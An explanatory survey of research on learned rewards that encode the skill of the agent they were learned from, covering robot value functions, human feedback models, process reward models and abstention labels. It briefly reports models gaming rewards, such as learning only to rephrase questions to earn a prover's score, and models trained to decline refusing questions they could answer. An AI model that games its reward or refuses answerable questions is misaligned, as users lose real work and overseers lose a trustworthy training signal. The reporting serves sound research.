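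They also used the rewards to score recordings of people controlling a physical robot, but did not train a robot on them in the real world. The rewards scored the successful recording above the unsuccessful one in an average of 96.5 percent of pairs, compared with 53.9 percent for rewards the language model wrote without the graph.

### Values learned from a robot's own attempts

Developers deliberately train some robot models on what a particular robot can do. The company Physical Intelligence built one that folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how it improves through practice. It first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot. Then a robot attempts a task, people record whether it succeeded and sometimes step in to correct it, and the system trains on the results.

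The system's value function uses the camera images and the instruction to predict how many steps remain until success. It divides that number by the maximum number of steps allowed for the task and makes the result negative, so 0 means success and values near −1 mean success is far off. Suppose the limit is 1,000 steps and two robots face the same flat cardboard box. If one usually needs another 200 steps to assemble it and the other needs 600, the values are −0.2 and −0.6. The box and the goal are the same, so the difference comes entirely from the robots' abilities.

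The value function predicts how well whoever produced its training data is likely to do. At first, that data comes from people operating robots by remote control. Amin and colleagues explain that as the robot's own attempts accumulate, the predictions shift toward a mixture of the demonstrators' results and the robot's. The value of the same half-folded shirt can therefore change from one round of training to the next.

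This is useful for improving the same robot. The system compares the predicted value before and after a short series of actions to estimate their advantage, and marks them as good or bad. The robot then trains on all the data with these marks, so that it can later use the "good" mark to produce good actions. On some of the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The value function has to reflect the robot's abilities for this to work, since a good action for a skilled robot may be a mistake for a clumsy one.

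An engineer could cause problems by using those values as the reward for a different robot. Suppose the first robot often drops a box while turning it over, so its value function gives low values to partly turned boxes. A more dexterous robot that received those values as its reward at every step might avoid turning the box, even if turning it were the fastest way to finish. The engineer could instead reward the new robot for finishing and add only the changes in value from one step to the next. Because this is potential shaping, the old robot's clumsiness could slow the new robot's learning but would not change which behavior was best, provided the engineer handled the discount and the final step correctly.

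## Do people's judgments depend on how skilled the agent is?

The engineers at Physical Intelligence deliberately built their robot's abilities into its value function. People who score an agent may also take its abilities into account, without meaning to. A music teacher might praise a beginner for getting through a tune slowly and criticize an advanced student for the same performance. If people score artificial agents this way, a reward learned from their scores will depend on how good each agent already was.

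### The same step from three dogs

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues asked people recruited online to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without walking on green ones. After each step, the trainer moved a slider between −50 and 50. Its labels ranged from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats, and 0 meant doing nothing.

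The researchers told the trainers that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them examples of all three. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares. An alright dog avoided them but took a longer route than necessary, and a good dog took the shortest route that avoided them.

The dog actually followed a script, and the ratings had no effect on it. On its first two walks it behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the trainer's group. On the third walk it took the passable route in all three groups. The table gives the ratings for the first step of that walk.

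| First two walks | Mean rating | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Passable | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

Ratings were reliably above zero in the first group (p < 0.05) and below zero in the passable (p < 0.01) and good (p < 0.05) groups. The first group differed from each of the other two (p < 0.01), which did not differ significantly from each other.

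MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that people compare an action with what the agent has been doing, so their feedback resembles an advantage. The passable step is an improvement for a bad dog and a lapse for a good one. This explains the first and third rows well, but not the second. A dog that repeats its usual route does as well as usual, so its advantage is 0, yet it got the lowest mean rating. Those trainers may have been comparing it with the shortest route. They may also have been annoyed because the dog had ignored their ratings of two earlier, identical walks, whereas the bad dog seemed to have learned something.

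The experiment also covers only one step of one simple task. It varied the dog's habits but not its physical abilities, so every dog could have taken the short route. Researchers could test whether people make allowances for an agent that can't do better by showing them the same walk by a healthy dog and a lame one.

### Learning from praise that fades

If feedback resembles an advantage, a program can use it as one. MacGlashan and colleagues wrote an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) that does this. The agent's policy has adjustable parameters θ. When the agent takes action a in state s and the trainer gives feedback f, the program changes the parameters by

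Δθ = α f ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s).

Here ∇π(a | s) is the direction that makes the action more likely, and α sets the size of the change. Praise makes the action more likely and criticism makes it less likely. Dividing by π(a | s) keeps common actions from getting extra weight because the agent takes them often. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, these changes move the policy toward more total reward, although they can stop at a policy that is better only than similar policies.

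An action's advantage shrinks to 0 as the agent adopts it, so a trainer can stop praising a habit once the agent has it, and COACH will not change the habit. She can also praise a mediocre action while it is an improvement and criticize it later. COACH uses each piece of feedback to update the agent whose behavior prompted it, and never builds a reward function that could be passed on to a successor.

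In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that the original COACH can settle on the wrong behavior when later rewards are discounted, because its updates leave out the discount. They proved that a corrected version converges, at least to a point where small changes bring no immediate gain. The proof covers trainers who give the task's own rewards, mark actions right or wrong, or give exact advantages, though the people who scolded the passable dog for its usual route were not giving exact advantages.

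### Treating ratings as a fixed reward

Ratings that change with the agent's habits mislead a program that treats them as fixed. Suppose the porter can also take a road of 8 steps, worth 10 − 8 = 2. At first he always takes the road. Then he tries the ledge, worth 3, and a trainer who judges by advantage gives him +1. Later he discovers the path, worth 4, and takes it every day, so the trainer now gives the path 0. A program that has only these two ratings and treats both as reward will send him back to the ledge. Ratings of every route at every stage would correct this, but once the porter has settled on the path, the trainer rarely gets a chance to rate the ledge again.

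MacGlashan and colleagues produced a similar failure in a real TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, using an older method called TAMER. TAMER treats each rating as an example of the reward for an action and chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. The trainer wanted the robot to stay still whenever it saw a ball and to move forward if it saw only a cylinder.

1. She showed it the ball alone and gave it many quick rewards for staying still, which added up to a large number.
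2. She showed it the cylinder alone and trained it to move forward.
3. She showed it both, and it correctly stayed still.
4. She gave it one small reward for staying still, and it moved forward.

The last reward was smaller than the total from the first stage, so it lowered TAMER's estimate for staying still until the estimate for moving forward was higher. With COACH, any reward for staying still strengthens that behavior.

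COACH also learned all five behaviors in a broader test, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned three and failed at the two that the trainer built up from simpler ones. One of the researchers did all of this training, so the test shows that COACH can work on a real robot, but not how well it would work for most people.

### Judging the outcome or the decision

Comparisons between clips raise the same question as ratings. The method of Christiano and colleagues assumes that people prefer the clip with more total reward, which researchers call its partial return because the clip is only part of a longer run. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead prefer the clip with less regret. Regret measures how far the agent's actions fell short of the best ones available:

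regret = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)] = −Σ A\*(s, a).

The sum runs over the steps in the clip. The stars mean that the agent acts as well as it can from then on, so A\* is the optimal advantage. It is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for every other action.

Suppose each step has a reward of −1. One clip shows an agent taking two steps toward its goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both have a partial return of −2. The first has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, because the agent wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. Most people would presumably prefer the first clip, but a program based on partial return predicts they would choose at random.

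When luck is involved, people might use a third measure, which researchers call the change in expected return. It adds what happened in the clip to how good the agent's position is at the end, then compares the total with the agent's prospects at the start. The table gives all three measures for the porter, leaving out the road.

| Clip | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
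| He takes the path | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| He takes the ledge and crosses safely | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| He takes the ledge and falls | −2 | −6 | 1 |

People who judge by either of the first two measures usually prefer the safe crossing to the path, while those who judge by regret usually prefer the path. A lucky crossing and a fall count as the same mistake only under regret.

### Which one do people use?

To compare partial return with regret, Knox and colleagues taught people a game in which a van makes deliveries on a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earned 50, hitting a sheep lost 50, and the roads carried small penalties. After removing people who had not understood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

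They scored each model's predictions of these choices with a loss, where lower is better. Guessing scored 0.69, partial return 0.62 and regret 0.57. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of roughly 50, 54 and 57 percent for the choices people made. Regret predicts the choices better than partial return does, but it still leaves most of the variation in people's answers unexplained.

In another analysis, which held the difference in partial return constant, people tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. The researchers also used the preferences to learn rewards. With small sets of preferences, regret led to near-optimal driving more often than partial return did, but both always did with the largest sets.

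These results show that people look beyond the reward inside a clip, but not that they adjust for ability, since everyone judged the same van. The van's moves also always worked, so regret gives the same preferences as the change in expected return. But how good a position is depends on what the agent can do from there, so anyone who considers the position when judging a clip has to assume something about the agent's abilities.

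### Mistaking advantage for reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret but the program assumes they judge by partial return. Both models add up one number for each step and put the difference between the totals into the same formula. The program looks for the numbers that best reproduce people's choices, so if people judge by regret, it learns the optimal advantages and treats them as rewards.

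Using the learned advantages as reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged if the dynamics stay the same and the program learns the advantages exactly. Every state has at least one action with an advantage of 0, and no action has a positive advantage. The agent can therefore never collect more than 0, and it collects 0 only by taking a best action every time. This is a case of potential shaping, with each state's best achievable value as the potential.

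The advantages can even make learning easier, because the agent doesn't have to look ahead to find the right move. In tests on 100 small grid tasks, a standard learning algorithm learned faster from the approximate advantages than from the true reward. Knox and colleagues suggest this may be why methods that assume partial return work so well even though the assumption describes people poorly.

Approximate advantages can still cause problems for the original agent. If all the clips are equally long, adding the same amount to every step changes none of the predicted preferences, so the data can't determine that amount. Suppose the program adds 2 to every step. A detour with an advantage of −1 per step then gets a reward of +1 per step, and an agent can collect more reward by going in circles than by finishing. If the program subtracts 2 instead, an agent may hurry to end a task it should continue.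 Knox and colleagues reduced but did not eliminate the problem by adding clips that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of 0 for each extra step.

### A successor with better balance

The argument that exact advantages are harmless doesn't depend on the dynamics. Whatever an agent's body is like, it can't collect more than 0 in total, and it collects 0 by always taking actions with an advantage of 0, which were the best actions for the original agent. A successor trained on the original agent's exact optimal advantages will therefore copy that agent's best moves in every state, as long as those moves are still available. This reward works like a copied policy, whereas Ng and Russell hoped that a learned reward would let a successor work out what suits its own body.

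The porter's advantages show the cost.

| Route | Advantage for the porter | Advantage for a successor that never falls |
|---|---|---|
| Path | 4 − 4 = 0 | 4 − 8 = −4 |
| Ledge | 3 − 4 = −1 | 8 − 8 = 0 |

The porter's numbers are 0 for the path and −1 for the ledge, so if the successor learns from them, it takes the path and earns 4 instead of 8. If the porter learns from the successor's numbers, he takes the ledge and earns an average of 3 instead of 4. Both losses can occur even if the scorer judged perfectly.

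A program that correctly models judgments as based on regret won't treat advantage as reward, but it may still learn the wrong reward for the successor. A porter who gets 5 for every attempt at the ledge has the same advantages as one who gets 10 for every delivery, so a scorer who judges by regret would give the same answers about both. Knox and colleagues proved that enough of these answers determine the optimal policies, but their proof applies only to an agent with the dynamics the scorer had in mind.

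The optimal advantage depends on the agent's body but not on its current habits. For a porter who falls half the time, the ledge has an optimal advantage of −1 whether he usually takes the path, the road or the ledge. The dog's trainers seem to have used something closer to the current policy's advantage, which also changes as the agent improves. By that measure, the ledge has an advantage of +1 for a porter who always takes the road and −1 for one who always takes the path.

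Marklund and Van Roy (2024) proved in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that the advantage under any single policy, even a bad one, ranks all policies correctly if the dynamics stay the same. For a porter who always takes the road, the path has an advantage of +2 and the ledge +1, so the path still comes first. So if the successor has the same body, the scored agent's lack of skill is not a problem in itself. The problem arises when a program combines judgments from different stages of training, as in the case of the road. If the successor has a new body, the learned numbers can be wrong even when every judgment refers to the same policy.

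### When the scorer is wrong about the agent

A scorer who judges by advantage relies on her beliefs about what the agent can do, which may be wrong. Marklund and Van Roy give the example of a robot on a grid with a treasure on the far right. A scorer who wrongly believes that the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right will prefer clips in which it heads left. If a program treats her judgments as reward, the reward it learns will favor the left edge, and the robot will walk into the wall there.

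One proposal is that people judge a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the reward in the clip plus the reward they expect after it ends. The program learns the reward and the expectation as separate functions and keeps only the reward. The scorer's false belief makes the left edge look like a promising place to stop, but the program learns this as part of the expectation.

In a simulation on a grid of 25 squares, two artificial scorers judged the robot by the same goal, reaching a particular corner, but one scored it as if it could pass through walls. The program recovered the same reward from both scorers. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1, on a scale where the true rewards were 0 and 1.

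The method relies on scorers giving credit for what actually happens in the clip. If they judge by optimal advantage and are wrong about the dynamics, this method too recovers the wrong reward. Marklund and Van Roy tested it only on simulated scorers who followed their model, so we don't yet know how closely people follow that model.

### Teaching people how to judge

Researchers could also change how people judge instead of trying to model it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

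First, they showed people each clip's partial return or regret, with about 40 people in each group. People's choices then agreed more with whichever measure they saw (p < 0.01 for both). This shows that people's judgments can change, but the method isn't practical because calculating either measure requires the true reward.

The researchers next taught people to work out one of the two measures, with 10 people in each group. Both groups followed their training (p < 0.01). The researchers then taught new groups in the delivery game and asked them to judge clips of a spaceship trying to reach Earth. Training in partial return carried over to the new game (p < 0.01), but training in regret did not. The people trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect that the calculation tired them out. Regret training also had less room to improve the fit, because untrained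 people's judgments already fit the regret model better than the judgments of people trained in partial return fit the partial return model.

The cheapest change was to reword the question. Nine people in each group saw one of three versions:

- "Which path do you prefer?" was the neutral version.
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices toward partial return (p < 0.05).
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them slightly toward regret, but not significantly.

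A final experiment added luck by putting tunnels in the grid that sent the van to another tunnel at random. It is the most similar of these studies to the porter's ledge. The researchers wrote the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to judge by the change in expected return, but it moved the choices of the group of 10 people who saw it significantly toward regret (p < 0.05). With groups this small, the result may not replicate, but it suggests that researchers should test a question before relying on it.

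For a successor with a different body, judgments of outcomes seem more useful than judgments of decisions, because the reward collected in a clip doesn't depend on what else the agent could have done. But outcome judgments have drawbacks. Knox and colleagues describe a clip that ends just before a speeding car hits a wall. It has a higher partial return than a clip of a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. Longer clips would help. In the delivery game, people trained to judge by partial return also gave answers that led to poor rewards, even for the same van. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the limited information in partial-return judgments. They did not test whether any of their learned rewards worked for an agent with a different body.

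They also suggest collecting judgments of both outcomes and decisions, since the first would show that winning a lottery is better than losing and the second that buying a ticket is a bad idea. For the porter, judgments of outcomes would show that a safe crossing is better than the path by 4 and that a fall is worse than the path by 6. This is enough to choose a route for any successor whose chance of falling is known. Judgments of decisions would show that the ledge is worse than the path by 1 for the porter. If q is his chance of falling, then 4(1 − q) − 6q = −1, so the scorer must believe that he falls half the time. An engineer could check that belief against how often he actually falls.

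## Do reward models for language models absorb the skill of the models they were built on?

The people who rated the virtual dog let its past performance affect their scores. Developers of language models often build performance into the scores deliberately. To score one step of a solution to a math problem, they have a language model finish the solution several times from that point and count how often it reaches the right answer. They use the counts from these attempts, called rollouts, to train a process reward model, which then scores the steps of new solutions. The process reward model can help choose among finished solutions, guide a search for the next step or provide the reward in training.

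Suppose a solution begins with a correct step. A weak model finishes the solution eight times and gets the right answer twice, so the step scores 2/8 = 0.25. A strong model gets the right answer seven times out of eight, so the same step scores 0.875, and the difference comes entirely from the models' abilities.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that such a score measures value, not correctness. They work on Alibaba's Qwen language models and had trained process reward models this way themselves. A correct step gets a low score if the model can't finish the problem. A wrong step can get a high score if the model later repairs the mistake, and *Beyond the First Error* (2025) reports that this happens more often with models that reflect on their own reasoning.

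Many developers use a cruder label that hides some of the difference in ability. They count a step as correct if any of the eight attempts succeeds, so the weak and strong models above would give the same label. But a model that succeeds only 5 percent of the time from a correct step will fail all eight attempts, and so label the correct step as incorrect, with probability 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66. Requiring more than one success makes this error more likely. When Zhang and colleagues raised the threshold, their reward models got steadily less accurate.

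A model's ability can also change which step looks best. Suppose a step turns the problem into a hard integral. A strong model solves the integral and is nearly done, while a weak one gets stuck and would have done better with a longer method. A reward learned from the weak model's attempts will favor the longer method, even for a successor that can solve the integral.

### Rollouts, model judges and people

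Zhang and colleagues compared three kinds of label. They produced the first two for the same 860,000 solutions, one by running rollouts and the other by asking a larger language model to check each step. The third kind came from an existing set of about 264,000 examples labeled by people.

| Source of labels | Finding the first error | Choosing among eight solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 40.1 | 65.9 |
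| Language model as judge | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The middle column combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones. The last column gives the percentage of problems for which the chosen solution had the right answer. A simple majority vote among the eight solutions was right on 66.2% of problems.

The results on correct solutions suggest that the rollout labels partly recorded the inability of the models that did the rollouts. The reward model trained on these labels accepted 91.2 percent of correct solutions to easy problems but only 41.3 percent of correct solutions to olympiad problems, while the one trained on human labels accepted 95.3 and 87.3 percent. We would expect this if the models doing the rollouts often failed to finish hard problems from correct steps. But failed rollouts can't be the only problem, because an older set of rollout labels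 had the opposite effect. The reward model trained on those accepted 93.8 percent of correct olympiad solutions but found the error in only 7.4 percent of flawed ones.

The ranking reverses in the last column, although the differences are small. Zhang and colleagues point out that language models often reach right answers by faulty reasoning, and that this test checks only the answer. Rollout labels also predict the answer, so they suit the test. The rollouts and the eight solutions also came from the same family of models, so the ability recorded in the labels was close to that of the model that wrote the solutions.

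Developers sometimes want a reward model to reflect the ability of a particular language model. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) defines a partial solution's probability of success for a particular language model, and uses estimates of it to decide how much computation to spend on a problem. An estimate made for another model could lead to too many or too few attempts.

### Correcting for the labeling model

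Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, give a formula that separates encoded ability from the reward model's own mistakes. Let r be the score of a partial solution, q₁ the labeling model's true chance of finishing it correctly, and q₂ the chance for the model that now uses the score. Then

r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂).

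The difference r − q₁ is the reward model's prediction error, which tends to grow on unfamiliar problems because of distribution shift, the mismatch between the data a program learned from and the data it is later given. The difference q₁ − q₂ is the gap in ability between the strong and weak models. If a reward model has learned the strong model's score of 0.875 perfectly and a developer applies it to the weak model, the prediction error is 0 and the gap in ability is 0.625.

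Qiao and colleagues looked for both effects in a reward model for math problems that include images. On familiar kinds of problems, its scores averaged about the same as the labeling model's own success rate. They then had a weaker model finish each partial solution 16 times. Compared with the weaker model's success rate, the scores were too high on average, even on familiar problems, which is good evidence of encoded ability. The scores were further off on an unfamiliar set of problems, where both effects may have contributed.

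One remedy is to train several reward models and give more weight to the lower scores. This helps when the new model is weaker than the labeling model, but when it is stronger, the scores are already too low and the correction would increase the error.

In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) instead divide a step's score by the labeling model's success rate on the whole problem and cap the result at 1. If the weak model solves the problem from scratch 25 percent of the time and the strong one 87.5 percent, the correct step now scores 1 for both. Ding and colleagues had tested four labeling models on solutions that people had already checked. The models placed the first error too early mostly on problems they rarely solved. The more capable model they describe tended to place errors too late on problems it usually solved, because it could recover from the mistakes.

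Using labels from a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, the full method produced a reward model about as good as one trained on human labels. The method also filters the examples and softens labels near the first error, so the division accounts for only part of this result. Division also can't help with the integral, because if the weak model never finishes from that point, the score is 0, and dividing 0 by the model's success rate still gives 0.

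### Choosing whose ability to use

A developer can also choose the labeling model for its abilities. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, do this with a separate model called a prover, which finishes partial solutions written by the model in training. They reward a step for progress, meaning the prover's chance of success after the step minus its chance before. This is the step's advantage under the prover's policy. The full score for a step is

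Q(s, a) + αA′(s, a),

where Q is the trained model's own chance of success after the step, A′ is the prover's progress and α sets how much progress counts.

The strongest prover is not the best choice. If a prover solves a problem 95 percent of the time from any starting point, its chance of success stays the same whether the model being trained takes a useful step or just restates the question, so progress is 0 in both cases. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded models with a strong prover's chance of success instead of its progress, the models learned to do nothing but rephrase the question. A prover that almost always fails gives no useful signal either. Using the model being trained as its own prover adds nothing, because ordinary training on final answers already takes that model's advantages into account.

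One way to make a moderately stronger prover is to give the trained model K independent attempts and keep a correct one if there is any. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. For example, if p is 0.25 after a good step and 0.10 after a bad one, the stronger prover succeeds with probability 1 − 0.75ᴷ after the good step and 1 − 0.90ᴷ after the bad one.

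| Attempts | Success after the good step | Success after the bad step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Four attempts separate the steps best here. Setlur and colleagues also got the best results with four attempts in a search experiment with a 2-billion-parameter model, and did worse with 2 or 32.

They proved that a prover guarantees more improvement when its progress scores vary more across the steps the trained model takes, and less when those scores conflict with the trained model's own advantages. A weaker model can meet both conditions. In the search experiments, a 27-billion-parameter model did better with a 9-billion-parameter prover than with itself as the prover. In reinforcement learning, a 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both the 2-billion and 9-billion models. The trained models soon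 outperformed it, but its scores kept helping. Training with progress scores took about a sixth as many samples as training on final answers alone, and ended with accuracy more than 7 percent higher.

These scores encode the prover's abilities. When progress is summed over a whole solution, everything cancels except the prover's initial chance of success and the final result, as in potential shaping. The prover's limits therefore can't change which finished solution gets the highest total. But the training method credits each step only with its own progress, so a step that leads to an integral is still discouraged if the prover can't do integrals. The trained model's own chance of success, Q, works against this, because it rises as the model learns to finish the solution after that step.

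### Relearning the scores as the agent improves

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) scores an agent's actions using a reward model trained on its previous version's attempts. The agent is a language model that does household tasks in a text game, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. In each round, the current agent makes 10,000 attempts, and the reward model learns how often each action led to success. A new agent is then trained on the reward model's scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the previous agent, and makes the attempts for the next round.

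The penalty for moving away from the previous agent matters because the scores reflect what that agent could do and cover only the situations it encountered. Developers usually keep a model close to its version from before reinforcement learning, but Choudhury updates that reference version each round. The agent's success rate rose from 64.9 percent to 73.9, 85.8 and 88.1 percent over three rounds.

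In one run, training for too long on one set of scores lowered the agent's success rate from 82 to 70 percent, even as the reward model's scores kept rising. Choudhury attributes such failures to agents drifting away from the reward model's training data and to reward models trained on too few attempts. That explanation makes the drop mainly a case of distribution shift. Encoded ability alone would more likely slow the agent's progress than reverse it, because if the scores were exact, an agent that always took the highest-scoring action would do at least as well as the agent the scores came from.

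### When a better reward model trains a worse language model

Other reward models score a whole answer at once. Developers usually make one by taking an existing language model, replacing its text output with a single number and training it on comparisons of answers. The reward model can inherit some of the language model's skill at judging answers. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several language models on the same comparisons and tested how often each picked the best of four answers. On math, one built on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 71.6 percent, while one built on a Llama model ten times larger scored 69.9 percent. Qwen models are also strong at solving math problems.

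Any skill a reward model absorbs from the model it was built on is its own ability as a scorer, separate from the abilities of the agents whose answers it learned from. A reward model that is good at math can recognize a right answer without penalizing answers that another model couldn't have written.

Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models to train the same language model, an early version of Tulu 3 with 8 billion parameters. They also had each reward model pick the best of 16 answers from that model, without training it. The table leaves out three reward models that did badly on the benchmark.

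| Reward models | Benchmark | Best of 16 | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, with matching prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two built on Tulu, with other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The last two columns use different sets of tasks, so scores can be compared only within a column. Before training, the language model scored 54.1 on the tasks in the last column. The reward models built on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at picking answers, but training the language model with them barely improved it. Tulu 3 and Llama Instruct come from the same original Llama model and differ only in their later training.

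Encoded ability is an unlikely explanation. If these reward models had learned to penalize whatever Llama Instruct was bad at, they should have had trouble choosing among another model's answers, but they did that best of all. Distribution shift is more plausible, because choosing from 16 answers uses only what the language model already writes, while training changes what it writes and can lead to answers that the reward model scores wrongly. The results for the reward models with other prompts support this, since those models came from the Tulu lineage and still did worse.

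Malik and colleagues also found that reward models rank answers from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do. This could reflect the answers' familiar style as easily as their level of skill.

### A reward that one model can learn from and another can't

Slow learning could also explain why training on the Llama-based reward models achieved so little. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study the variance of the scores a reward model gives to a language model's own answers. If nearly all the answers get the same score, the language model improves slowly, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly. They proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3. Other things equal, a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum time 10 times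 longer.

They then proved that the best reward model can depend on the language model it trains. Suppose a problem has two excellent solutions, one by algebra and one by geometry. One reward model gives a high score only to the algebraic solution, and another only to the geometric one. A language model that sometimes writes the algebraic solution but almost never the geometric one will learn quickly from the first reward model and very slowly from the second. The reverse is true for a language model with the opposite tendencies. The proof assumes a simplified language model with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, and exact calculations where real training uses samples.

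In experiments, Razin and colleagues used a high-quality reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. They compressed its scores to make a version that still ranked every pair of answers correctly but had a variance of 0.111. A language model with 2.8 billion parameters learned more slowly from this version than from less accurate reward models with variances between 0.314 and 0.630. In another experiment, they trained several Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models, and the best reward model differed between language models.

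This dependence on the language model can arise without encoded ability or distribution shift. A person who had never seen either language model could have written the algebra and geometry rewards, and those rewards could score every answer as intended. The two language models would still differ in how fast they find the answers that earn a high score. Low variance in scores would also fit the results for the Llama-based reward models, because picking the best of 16 answers requires only a correct ranking, while training also depends on the gaps between scores. Measuring the variance of these reward models' scores on the Tulu model's answers would test this explanation.

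### When "I don't know" is the right answer

The best response to a factual question can depend on the model's ability. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer −1 and "I don't know" 0. A model with a 20 percent chance of being right averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 if it answers, so it should say "I don't know". A model with a 90 percent chance averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so it should answer. The same three rewards suit both models, but a label marking "I don't know" as the best response to this question suits only the weaker one.

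Comparisons of individual answers are less of a problem, because "I don't know" is better than a wrong answer and worse than a right one, whichever model gives it. But if a weak model supplied the answers, the data may contain many wrong answers to hard questions and few right ones. A reward model could then learn that declining to answer is best whenever a question looks hard.

A scorer who judges decisions creates a problem that is harder to solve. She may prefer "I don't know" to a lucky guess, just as she may prefer the path to a lucky crossing of the ledge. But the guess can match word for word the answer of a model that knew the fact, and a reward model that sees only the question and the answer has to give both the same score.

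*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on declining to answer, distinguishes whether anyone could answer a question, whether a particular model is confident enough to answer it, and whether answering would conflict with human values. Some of the methods it covers build one model's knowledge into the labels. One replaces a model's wrong or uncertain answers with "I don't know" and trains on the result. Those labels are right for that model at first, but they go out of date if the model learns more, and they could be wrong for a different model from the start.

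Wen and colleagues also report that training models to decline can make them refuse questions they could have answered. This can happen even when the labels match what the model knows, so unnecessary refusals alone don't show that a model has inherited another's ignorance. Researchers could test for inherited ignorance by training two copies of a strong model, one on labels based on its own knowledge and one on labels based on a weaker model's. If the second copy refused more questions that the original could answer, the weaker model's ignorance would be the likely cause.

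Labels can depend on a supplied text instead of a model's knowledge. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) started with 100 expert-written questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. For each question, they made three sets of ten passages that included the one with the answer, and three more sets that left out both that passage and related ones that might give the answer away. Four language models with 14 billion to 744 billion parameters then answered the questions using only the passages.

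When the passages didn't contain the answer, the labels favored declining over attempting an answer. This applied to the smallest and largest models, and even to a model that had memorized the law. These labels reflect the task's requirement that a legal answer rest on the evidence provided, so they remain correct for a more knowledgeable successor.

The labels are less satisfactory when the passages do contain the answer. Any attempt then ranks above "I don't know", and accuracy counts only when both models attempted an answer. A model that reads too poorly to find the answer and responds "I don't know" therefore ranks below one that makes up an answer. This could teach a weak model to guess, although the labels don't encode a model's inability.

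The reward models also had trouble learning what the labels meant. Refusals tend to be short, and the scoring method was sensitive to length. Training on the original legal comparisons raised one model's accuracy only from 59.3 to 61.9 percent. When Franzone and colleagues rewrote the answers to have similar lengths, it reached 81.8 percent, and adding general comparisons brought it to 84.9 percent. They tested only how well the reward models choose between answers and did not use them to train another model to write answers, so a successor trained on these rewards might still learn to decline at the wrong times.

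## Does such a reward hold a more capable successor back, or lead it into harm?

If a strong language model learns when to say "I don't know" from a weaker model's labels, it may decline questions it could have answered. This wastes ability, but nobody gets a wrong answer. Other errors in a learned reward can make a capable successor do damage that the scored agent never did.

A successor may inherit an avoidance, such as keeping to the porter's path even though it would never fall off the ledge. It may also treat an inherited workaround as a goal. Or its reward may lack a prohibition on something because the scored agent was never able to do it.

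### Inherited avoidance

In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) built a grid in which the demonstrator could move only up, down, left and right, while the successor could also move diagonally. The demonstrations went along the top row and down the right-hand column to a goal in the far corner. The diagonal shortcut therefore ran through squares that no demonstration had visited.

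One existing method tested learns how close each state is to the goal and rewards the successor for getting closer. It gives demonstrated states values that rise toward the goal, but it pushes the value of every state the successor visits toward 0. A successor that leaves the demonstrated route loses reward immediately and gets it back only by returning to the route or reaching the goal. Successors trained with this method or the other standard ones never found the shortcut.

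Li and colleagues changed how the program values new states. When the successor passes between two states for which the program has high-confidence values, the program fills in values for the states between them. With this change, the successor took the diagonal. In a maze where the demonstrator could use only a tenth of the available acceleration, the successor needed 100 steps on average, compared with 113 under the older method. The fix requires a task with a definite goal state.

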